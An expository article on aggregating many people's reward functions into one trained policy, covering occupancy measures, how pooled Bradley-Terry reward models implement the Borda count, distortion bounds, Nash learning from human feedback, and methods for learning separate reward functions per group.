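# Aggregating Many People's Reward Functions into One Trained Policy

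## What does it mean to combine many reward functions into one policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The textbook version has one reward function, and the best behaviour is whatever earns the most reward. Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing a single way for the system to behave when several people each have their own reward function. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. The problem has become practical because developers train language models on many people's judgements and then release one model to all of them.

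### One environment, many rewards

The standard model of this setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R(s,a) assigns a number to each pair of state s and action a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

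Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Suppose a second person in the house wants 64°F. The heater and walls are the same for both people, and only the reward differs. Their comfortable bands do not overlap, so no temperature pleases both. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) defines the general problem as one in which n people share the same states, actions and transitions, and each person i has a reward function R_i.

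What a policy is worth to person i is its return:

J_i(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ R_i(s₀,a₀) + γ·R_i(s₁,a₁) + γ²·R_i(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The factor (1 − γ) only sets the scale, so that a policy earning 1 at every step has a return of 1. An undiscounted version takes the average reward per step over an endless run. For the thermostat, J_i is roughly the share of time that person i is comfortable.

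### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy is an awkward object to compare or average, because what it does in one state determines which states it meets next. The occupancy measure removes the difficulty. It records how much of its time a policy spends on each state-action pair, with early moments weighted more heavily:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s) · π(a|s)

These numbers are never negative and add up to 1. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, prove the fact that makes them useful. Write out the return as a sum over time, split each term by state and action, and swap the order of the two sums. The time index disappears, and what remains is

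J_i(π) = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) · R_i(s,a)

This is the dot product of two lists of numbers. The first depends on the policy and the environment and is the same for everyone. The second depends only on person i's reward function.

Not every list of shares is achievable. Suppose the house starts at 64°F and the temperature moves at most one degree per step. No policy can then spend part of its time at 70 and none at 67. The flow constraints express this condition for every state s:

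Σ_a d(s,a) = (1 − γ)·μ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) · d(s′,a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s|s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The time spent in a state has to match the rate of arrivals there. The equations are linear, so together with the condition that no share is negative, they define a convex region with flat sides, called the occupancy polytope. Every point in it corresponds to a policy, in which the probability of taking an action in a state is the fraction of time in that state that goes to that action: π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a d(s,a). If the policy never visits a state, the denominator is zero and any action probabilities will do; Alamdari and colleagues give all actions equal probability.

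Policies can be averaged properly by averaging their occupancy measures. For example, a system might start in the middle of a corridor, with one policy that always moves left and another that always moves right. If we average their action probabilities in each state, the system picks a random direction at every step. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives a policy that picks a direction at random once, at the start, and keeps going that way. Each person's expected return under this policy is exactly midway between their returns under the original two.

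Because each return is linear in d, each person has an optimal policy at a corner of the polytope, and the corners are deterministic policies. A nonlinear objective, like several discussed later, can have its optimum on an edge or in the interior. Milosevic and Scherf point out that such problems are well behaved if the objective is concave and one can optimize over the polytope directly. But the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so training a network may stop at a local optimum.

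### A triangle of policies

With a single state, the flow constraints only require that the shares add up to 1, and the occupancy measure is the policy. If there are three actions A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle. Its corners are the policies "always A", "always B" and "always C", and every other point is a lottery over the three.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, consider two groups with opposite preferences over three options, A, B and C. The first group values them at 1, ½ and 0, and the second values them at 0, ½ and 1. If the policy chooses the options with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, the groups' expected returns are J₁ = p_A + ½p_B and J₂ = ½p_B + p_C.

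A policy is Pareto optimal when no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one. This is a minimal requirement for a collective choice. If everyone has the same favourite policy, it requires choosing that policy or one that everyone likes equally well. In this triangle, J₁ and J₂ add up to 1 at every point, so any gain for one group is a loss for the other, and every policy is Pareto optimal.

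Small changes in B's value affect which policies are Pareto optimal. If both groups value B at 0.6, any policy that uses both A and C can be improved for everyone by moving equal amounts of probability from each to B, so the Pareto optimal policies are those that don't use both A and C. If both groups value B at only 0.4, a coin toss between A and C is better for both, giving each 0.5, so the Pareto optimal policies are those that never use B. In all three cases, "always A" and "always C" are Pareto optimal, and so is a continuous range of compromises between them. Choosing within that range requires a further principle, such as the utilitarian, Nash or max-min objective.

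### Rules for choosing, and infinitely many options

List's *Social choice theory* (2013) describes the field as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or welfare, into collective outputs. Condorcet and Borda founded it in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen did much to develop its modern form. Here, a social choice rule is any procedure that takes everyone's reward functions, or only the rankings they imply, and returns one policy.

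Classical voting rules assume a short list of candidates. Under the Borda count with m candidates, a voter gives m − 1 points to a first choice, m − 2 to a second, and so on down to zero. Reward functions supply the rankings, since person i prefers whichever policy has the higher J_i, but there are too many policies to list. Three actions in each of 20 states already make 3²⁰ deterministic policies, about 3.5 billion, and Alamdari and colleagues call voting over such a list "patently impractical". If lotteries over policies are also candidates, the candidates fill the whole polytope. There is then always another policy between any two, so nobody has a second choice, and Borda points can't be assigned by counting places. Alamdari and colleagues measure volumes of the polytope instead.

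### Language models as the one-step case

In a language model, the state is a prompt x and the action is an entire response y. The episode ends after the response, which does not affect which prompt comes next. The reward scores the response as a whole, and there is usually no discounting. Lambert notes that conversations of several turns can bring back the longer horizon. The return J_i is then the average of person i's reward r_i(x,y) over the prompts and the model's responses to them. For each prompt, the possible policies form a higher-dimensional version of the triangle, with one corner per possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) and responses 100 tokens long, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ corners.

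Nobody can write down r for a good answer, so developers estimate it from human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four outputs, trained a reward model on the picks, and then trained the language model against it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same method to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pairwise comparison within each ranking. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model against that reward model.

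The link between comparisons and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each is predicted to win half of the comparisons between them. If their rewards differ by 1, the better response is predicted to win 73 percent, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between rewards, so we cannot learn that person's zero point from comparisons. The constant doesn't affect which policy has the highest sum of returns, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount. But it can change which policy has the highest product of returns, or the highest return for the worst-off person.

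The last stage maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's own responses, so it grows as the two models part ways. A larger β holds the model closer to where it started. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. (Some authors, including Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write 1/β where this formula has β.)

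If the policy can take any form, the objective has an exact solution in which π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, which corresponds to a 62 to 38 split in people's comparisons. At β = 1 the trained model reproduces that split. At β = 0.1 it produces the more popular response 148 times as often as the other, so a modest majority among the labelers can become near-unanimity in the model.

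Preference training is now one stage of a longer process. Lambert places it after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer in the expected format, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Aggregation matters most in the preference stage, because checkable results, such as whether a program passes its tests, do not depend on who is asking.

### Noise or disagreement

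The training objective contains a single reward function r, although the comparisons used to fit it came from dozens of people. The amount of harm this causes depends on why their answers differ.

People's reward functions may differ because there is a right answer and people report it imperfectly. In that case, adding more people reduces the error. If 101 jurors each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. Reward functions may also differ because people want different things. If 60 percent want one response and 40 percent want another, a larger sample measures that split more precisely but does not help the 40 percent, who have made no error. Alamdari and colleagues take this second view and contrast it with earlier work that treated each person's reward function as a noisy copy of one true reward.

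Agreement rates alone cannot show whether labelers disagree because of noise or because they hold different views. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. That rate would result if everyone held the same view and reported it correctly about 84 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), or if no one made mistakes but opinion split 84 to 16 on every question. Asking the same person twice, or recording who gave which answer, would help distinguish these cases, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one labeler for reasons of cost. Presumably both contribute and the mix varies by topic, with noise a fair description of disagreements over which summary is clearer but a poor one of disagreements over abortion.

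### One policy or one each

People who really disagree don't all have to get the same model behaviour. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) infers a separate reward function and policy for each user from a crowd's comparisons. Zhong and colleagues also learn a separate reward function for each party, but they produce one collective policy for everybody. Both approaches have to learn separate reward functions, but personalisation never requires trading one person's return against another's.

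If one user likes short answers and another likes long ones, a personalised model can suit both, and there is little reason to make them compromise. Personalisation helps less with choices that affect people other than the user, such as whether a model will help to write a misleading political advertisement. Ouyang and colleagues, who suggested models that adapt to different groups, acknowledged that such models might still affect the wider society. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring can narrow what a user reads and reinforce existing views. This has led to calls for limits on personalisation, but setting those limits is also a decision for many people at once.

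Developers who release one model make a collective choice, whether or not they adopt a rule for combining people's preferences. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), standard preference training rarely uses social choice mechanisms, and fitting a single reward model settles disagreement among annotators "only implicitly".

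## What is lost when everyone's comparisons are pooled into one reward model?

Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons combines their preferences by a definite rule. In the simplest case, that rule is the Borda count.

### The Borda count inside a Bradley-Terry fit

Take one prompt and a short list of responses. Suppose that labelers compare every pair equally often, and often enough to reveal P(y ≻ z), the share of people who prefer y to z. Suppose also that the reward model can score each response independently of the others. With σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the Bradley-Terry model predicts that y beats z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)). The fit minimises

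− Σ_{y,z} P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side adds up the shares of people who rank y above each alternative, so it is y's Borda count, up to scale. If we let y tie with itself, which adds half a win to both sides, the left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament players.

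The equation makes each response's predicted total wins correct, but predictions for particular pairs can be very wrong. Suppose A and B are two different answers, and C is a clumsier version of B. Sixty percent of people rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons against each rival. B wins only 40 percent against A but all of them against C, for an average of 70 percent. B therefore gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above A's. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy will produce B about 21 times as often as A.

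This may well be a good outcome, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority, and the usual criticism is that Borda rewards blandness. The effect of C is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher reward, so adding a response that nobody ranks first reverses the order of the other two.

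Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so which answer wins can depend on how many paraphrases of each happen to be sampled. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It keeps near-duplicates from shifting the rewards if small changes in a response cause only small changes in its win rates, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

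Data cleaning can also change the winner. Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's label before fitting the reward model, because they consider minority labels noise. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats both rivals, so A now wins, although the three responses and the people are the same.

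### Disagreements that cancel out

Zhong and colleagues designed their example of two groups to show what pooling hides. One group values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other values them at 0, ½ and 1. If the groups are the same size, every pair splits 50-50, so all three responses get the same reward and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. With a finite sample, chance will favour one of the three, and if that is A or C, one group gets a response it values at 0.

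If the developer keeps a record of who made each comparison, the two sets of rewards can be learned separately. A Nash or max-min objective that has to pick one response then picks B, which gives each group ½. (A coin toss between A and C has the same expected returns, but it always leaves one group with 0.)

Pooling also hides how much people care. Suppose both groups value B at 0.9, and people always choose the response they prefer. Every pair still splits 50-50, although B's average value is now 0.9 and A and C each average 0.5. If both groups value B at 0.1 instead, the comparisons are the same, but B has the lowest average. Group labels don't help, because each group's ranking is the same in both cases.

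### Who bears the cost of averaging

When groups disagree about a pair of responses, the best single prediction is the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose one group prefers y to z 90 percent of the time, and a second group, one-tenth as large, prefers y 10 percent of the time. The pooled prediction is 83 percent, which is 7 points from the majority's figure and 73 points from the minority's.

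Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this observation into a bound on what they call the alignment gap. To find a group's gap, compare the pooled policy with the policy that training on the group's own rewards would give, and score both by the group's own rewards minus the KL penalty. If group u makes up a share w_u of the population, then

gap_u ≥ C · ε_u · (1 − w_u) / β²

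Here ε_u measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, using the total variation distance between the groups' choice probabilities, and C collects constants that depend on the features and the policy. The bound is larger when the group is small, when its preferences are distinctive, and when the KL penalty is weak.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. I would read that narrowly if the benchmark is each group's own ideal policy, because no single policy, however it is chosen, can match the ideals of two groups that want opposite things. The bound also indicates which group loses more. At a ratio of ten to one, the factor 1 − w_u is ten times as large for the minority as for the majority.

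In their small-scale test, the two groups had compatible preferences. Eighty percent of the simulated labelers preferred film reviews with positive sentiment, and 20 percent preferred short ones. After pooled training, GPT-2 wrote reviews that were positive but long. A policy trained with a max-min objective wrote reviews that were both positive and short, so in this case pooling left the minority's preference unmet even though both groups could have been satisfied.

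In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different preferences. They varied the ratio between the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
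| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the minority's loss in accuracy occurs as the ratio of majority to minority rises from 1:1 to 2:1, where accuracy for the minority falls below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy for the majority improves little. A developer could easily miss the problem, because overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1. The labelers were simulated, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how large the effect would be among real people.

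Pooling leaves a minority some influence. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the pooled reward model predicts. If rewards are linear in known features and the model faces the same mix of queries as in training, everyone's expected welfare is the same as if a randomly drawn labeler chose each response. A group that supplies one labeler in eleven would fare as if it chose one response in eleven. When everyone else wants the opposite, that is worse for the group than a coin toss, and a weak KL penalty reduces its influence further. Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Pooled training left some of them worse off than random choice would have, but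 so did the policy that maximised total welfare.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers response y to response z, the Borda count never ranks z above y. Real reward models can rank z above y, because they compute rewards from features that responses share and so cannot score each response independently. These shared features also let them score responses that nobody has compared.

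Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features, detail and clarity. Sixty percent of people give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 2. The other 40 percent give detail −2 and clarity 1. Everyone likes clarity, but the minority dislikes detail more. Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are of two kinds:

- One response has an extra unit of detail and the same clarity. The majority chooses it and the minority rejects it, so it wins 60 percent of the time.
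- One response has an extra unit of detail and an extra unit of clarity. The majority chooses it, and the minority still rejects it because of the detail, so it also wins 60 percent of the time.

Extra clarity made no difference to the win rate, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives clarity a weight of 0 and detail a weight of about 0.41. If one response has one unit more clarity and one unit less detail than another, everyone prefers it, the majority by 1 and the minority by 3, but the fitted model scores it 0.41 lower. Adding comparisons like this one to the data corrects the error once they make up about 2 percent of the total.

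Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such reversals are possible even when people compare every pair equally often. Their theorem covers linear rewards fitted with a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof uses six responses, two of which differ by a vanishingly small amount. Everyone agrees which of those two is better, but their comparison has almost no effect on the loss. Fitting rewards this way can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the resulting ranking to match the majority preference on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so.

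A linear reward corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model and freezing the rest. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends the failure to more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. These are worst-case results, in which the data can be chosen to make the model fail. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity holds if the data are balanced, meaning that the differences between compared responses point evenly in all directions, though majority consistency can still fail.

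Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule, which ranks responses one at a time in order of Copeland score, skipping any that a linear reward could not place next without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that each person's ranking is linear in the features. In October 2026, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy dropped that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies both axioms. If majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough majority constraints to break it but keep every unanimous one.

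This repair covers only the responses in the data set, since a new response gets the linear reward with no correction. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for pairs that the linear part gets wrong. They tested the result on data in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The linear part reversed 1.39 percent of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51 percent for a linear Bradley-Terry fit. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44 and 2.24 percent. The method was fitted to these same preferences, so the test shows that a linear reward can come close to satisfying the axioms on known responses but leaves open whether it would do so on new ones.

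### How much average welfare can pooling lose?

Even someone who cares only about the average person has reason to worry about pooling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss. They assume that person i values each response y at u_i(y), between 0 and 1, and chooses y over z with probability σ(η · (u_i(y) − u_i(z))), where η is the sharpness of people's choices. At η = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and at η = 10 someone who values y at 1 and z at 0 almost always chooses y.

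Because σ flattens out, a strong preference moves the win rate by less than its strength would warrant. Suppose η = 10 and 4.8 percent of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 95.2 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group chooses A almost every time, while the large group is nearly indifferent and chooses against A only 52.5 percent of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons against every rival. All the other pairs also split evenly, so the pooled data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average value is about 0.048, five times that of any other response.

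Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare of the policy actually chosen. Gölz and colleagues used examples like this one to show that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

This bound is 1.08 at η = 1, 1.31 at η = 2 and 5.0 at η = 10, and for large η it is close to η/2. More data of the same kind will not lower it. Inconsistent choices are useful because how often people choose against their own preference helps show how strong that preference is. As choices approach perfect consistency, that information disappears and the bound grows without limit.

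Training on a pooled reward model with no KL penalty yields a policy that always produces the Borda winner. The policy's distortion is at most D(η)², and for sharp choices it is at least about η, twice the unavoidable minimum, so it lies somewhere between order η and order η². The same bounds apply to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, such as Chatbot Arena.

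Keeping the policy close to a reference policy can make distortion much worse, growing exponentially in η, when labelers mostly compare responses that the reference policy rarely produces. In the earlier example with A, B and the clumsy C, the comparisons with C caused the reward model to rank A and B incorrectly. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the trained policy has to choose between A and B, the pair that the reward model ranks incorrectly. Gölz and colleagues built a more extreme case on this pattern. They left open how bad the distortion can be when labelers compare responses drawn from the reference policy.

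### Nash learning from human feedback

One alternative is to do without a reward model and train on the pairwise preferences directly. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses do not lose, on average, to those of any other policy:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. This describes a two-player game, and developers can approach its equilibrium by training a policy against earlier versions of itself. (Despite the name, the method has nothing to do with the Nash objective, which maximises the product of returns.)

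For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory that Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. If three equal groups rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and the maximal lottery chooses each response a third of the time. A single reward model must rank the three in some order or score them all equally, so it cannot represent the cycle.

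The distortion of Nash learning is exactly D(η), the lowest possible, and the proof is short. Let U(π) be the average welfare of policy π. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve σ by straight lines, which gives

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ η · ( ¼·U(π) − ℓ·U(π′) ), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

Now let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average welfare. The Nash policy does not lose to any other, so the left-hand side is at least zero, and U(π′)/U(π) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η). The proof for the Borda winner uses the straight-line bound twice, which is why D(η) is squared there. The Nash guarantee also holds with a KL penalty, for any reference policy and any choice of compared pairs, if the benchmark is the best policy that stays equally close to the reference.

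Nash learning has a better worst case, but it does not give a better result every time. Suppose the 60 percent in the earlier example who prefer A to B value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. B is far better on average, at 0.94 against 0.6. If people always choose what they prefer, A wins every majority vote and Nash learning always produces it, whereas the Borda winner is B. At η = 10, the majority chooses inconsistently because its preference is weak, so A wins only 44 percent of its comparisons with B and Nash learning avoids A. Nash learning also cannot recover information that pooling has erased. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, every pair splits 50-50, so every policy is a maximal lottery and B has no advantage.

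### Guarantees for each group

Distortion concerns the population's average, so a policy with low distortion can still serve particular groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. As the data grow, the bound on each group's distortion approaches D(η), measured against the best single policy for that group. The algorithm keeps a separate lottery over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. The resulting policy may treat members of different groups differently, so it does not solve the problem of choosing one behaviour for everyone.

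Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. The six groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The worst-off group's average distortion (lower is better) was 1.08 with the groupwise method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, which raised the population's average welfare but lowered that of several groups.

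## How are separate reward functions learned for different people?

A developer who wants to maximise the product of the groups' returns, or the lowest return, needs a reward function for each group to estimate how well that group would fare under a policy. How much the developer can learn about these reward functions depends on what the data set records. Some data sets label every comparison with the group it came from. Others show only which comparisons came from the same person, and many do not show even that.

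### Labelled groups and shared features

The obvious method is to fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, but this takes a lot of data. If a reward is a weighted sum of 2,880 features of a response, each group's model has 2,880 weights to learn, or 69,120 across 24 groups, and a small group may have supplied only a few hundred comparisons.

Zhong and colleagues cut the number of weights by assuming that groups differ in only a few ways. They write group m's reward as

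R_m(x,y) = α_m · Uᵀφ(x,y) + C₀

Here φ(x,y) is a list of d features, which can come from the last hidden layer of a language model. U is a table of weights, shared by all groups, that reduces the features to r scores, where r is much smaller than d. α_m lists the weight that group m puts on each score, and C₀ is a constant that keeps all rewards positive. If r is 3, the scores might represent, say, warmth, detail and caution, though nobody picks them in advance. The 24 groups then share 8,640 weights and have three each of their own, for a total of 8,712.

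Zhong and colleagues fit U and every α_m together, choosing the values that make everyone's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. All the comparisons help to determine U, but each group keeps its own α_m, so two groups can still want opposite things. With M groups and n comparisons from each, the error for every group is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√( (1/n) · ( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) )

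The error is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted reward gaps between the responses that the group compared. The r² term comes from learning a group's own numbers, and adding groups does not reduce it. The middle term comes from learning U and falls as more groups share it. Quadrupling the comparisons from each group halves the error.

Fitting one group's d weights separately gives an error of about √(d/n), so sharing helps only if the number of groups is well above r². With two or three groups, the bound offers little or no gain. The groups must also vary enough to reveal all r scores. If no group cares about caution, for example, the comparisons can't show how to measure it. Finally, n must be much larger than d, so the theorem does not cover a group with a few hundred comparisons and thousands of features, which is where sharing would be most useful.

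Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 groups, 24 features and three underlying scores. Joint fitting led to policies with higher Nash welfare than separate fitting at every sample size they tried, from 150 to 3,000 comparisons for the groups with the least data. Separate fitting improved with more data, but a pooled reward model stayed well short of the best policy. Weighting the groups equally in the pooled fit did not close the gap, so unequal amounts of data were not the only cause, although some groups had supplied twice as many comparisons as others. The simulated rewards had the structure that the joint method assumes, which favours that method.

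In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to individual labelers. Each person has a short list of weights, and the shared part can be any learned function of the features, such as a neural network. For people who have supplied too few comparisons to estimate even a short list, Park, Liu and colleagues propose clustering them and fitting one reward model per cluster. This gives each model more data but ignores differences within the cluster.

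### Allowing for errors in the estimates

A policy that maximises welfare under estimated rewards tends to favour responses whose rewards are overestimated. Pessimistic optimisation guards against this by evaluating each policy under the least favourable rewards that are still plausible given the data.

Suppose response A has estimated rewards of 0.6 for one group and 0.5 for another, each accurate to within 0.05. Response B has estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.7 for the same groups. The first is also accurate to within 0.05, but the second could be off by 0.4 because the second group has hardly ever compared responses like B. The product of the estimates is 0.30 for A and 0.42 for B. The product of the lowest plausible values is 0.25 for A and 0.17 for B, so A ranks higher under a pessimistic Nash objective.

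Zhong and colleagues' version has two steps. They first build a confidence set for each group, containing every reward function within a certain distance of the estimate. The error bound above sets this distance, so that with high probability all the true rewards lie in their sets. They then choose

π̂ = argmax_π min W( J₁(π), …, J_M(π) )

where the minimum runs over all combinations of reward functions in the sets. W is the average return for the utilitarian objective, the lowest return for max-min, and the M-th root of the product for Nash.

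For all three objectives, the welfare of π̂ falls short of the best achievable by at most a constant times

C* · √( (1/n) · ( r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ) ) )

C* measures how poorly each group's comparisons cover the responses the best policy would give. It is large if the best policy relies on features that some group has rarely compared.

The proof splits the shortfall into three parts. The first is the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value. The second is the best policy's pessimistic value minus that of π̂, which cannot be positive because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. The third is the pessimistic value of π̂ minus its true value, which cannot be positive if the true rewards lie in the confidence sets. Only the first part can then add to the shortfall, so the data need to cover the best policy but not every other policy.

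A developer therefore needs about the same amount of data for any of the three objectives. If groups have supplied different amounts, n is the smallest of those amounts, even for the utilitarian objective. No method can guarantee a shortfall below the order of C*·√(r/n), so with many groups the bound is within a factor of roughly √r of the best possible.

The guarantee compares π̂ only with other deterministic policies. In the earlier example where two groups both value the compromise B at 0.4, the best deterministic policy for max-min gives each group 0.4, although a coin toss between A and C would give each 0.5. The constant C₀ affects only the Nash objective, and as C₀ rises, the best policy under it moves towards the utilitarian one. The simulation could check all 729 deterministic policies, but checking every policy is impossible for a language model.

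### When nobody recorded the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing missing labels and refitting the model. It requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person, and the developer has to set the number of clusters in advance. The procedure is as follows:

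1. Start with one reward model for each cluster.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each reward model makes that person's whole set of choices, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest result.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the models settle.

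Assigning people to the right reward model takes several comparisons from each person. Suppose one model gives each of a person's choices a probability of 0.8 and another gives 0.5. After one comparison, the person's choice is only 1.6 times as likely under the first model as under the second, but after ten, the full set of choices is about 110 times as likely. Each person counts entirely towards one model, even if their choices fit two almost equally well.

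In Chakraborty and colleagues' test, GPT-4 simulated 60 users, half with one set of preferences and half with another. The method sorted every user correctly after the fourth round on all three data sets. This was an easy case because the users formed two distinct groups and the researchers had set the number of clusters to two.

With too few clusters, people with different preferences share a reward model, so the problems of pooling return within each cluster, while with too many, each model has less data. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ran the same algorithm on 200 simulated people, all with different preferences, and used the fitted models to estimate the population's average reward. Two clusters gave a better estimate than a single pooled model, but results got worse with three and five. The researchers suggest that the clusters had too little data or that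 the algorithm had settled on a poor solution.

I expect too many clusters to do more damage under a max-min objective, because a spurious cluster with a badly estimated reward can become the "worst-off group" that the whole policy is optimized for. Even with unlimited data, choosing the number of clusters partly means deciding who counts as a group. Max-min does not protect a minority that the algorithm merges into a larger cluster. Zhong and colleagues take the list of groups as given, so someone else has to make that decision, but it is at least visible.

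### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

Preference data sets often don't record who made each comparison, so in effect each person contributes one anonymous choice. Opposite preferences then cancel out, as in the earlier example of two groups with reversed rankings, and the data don't determine which response is best under a Nash or max-min objective.

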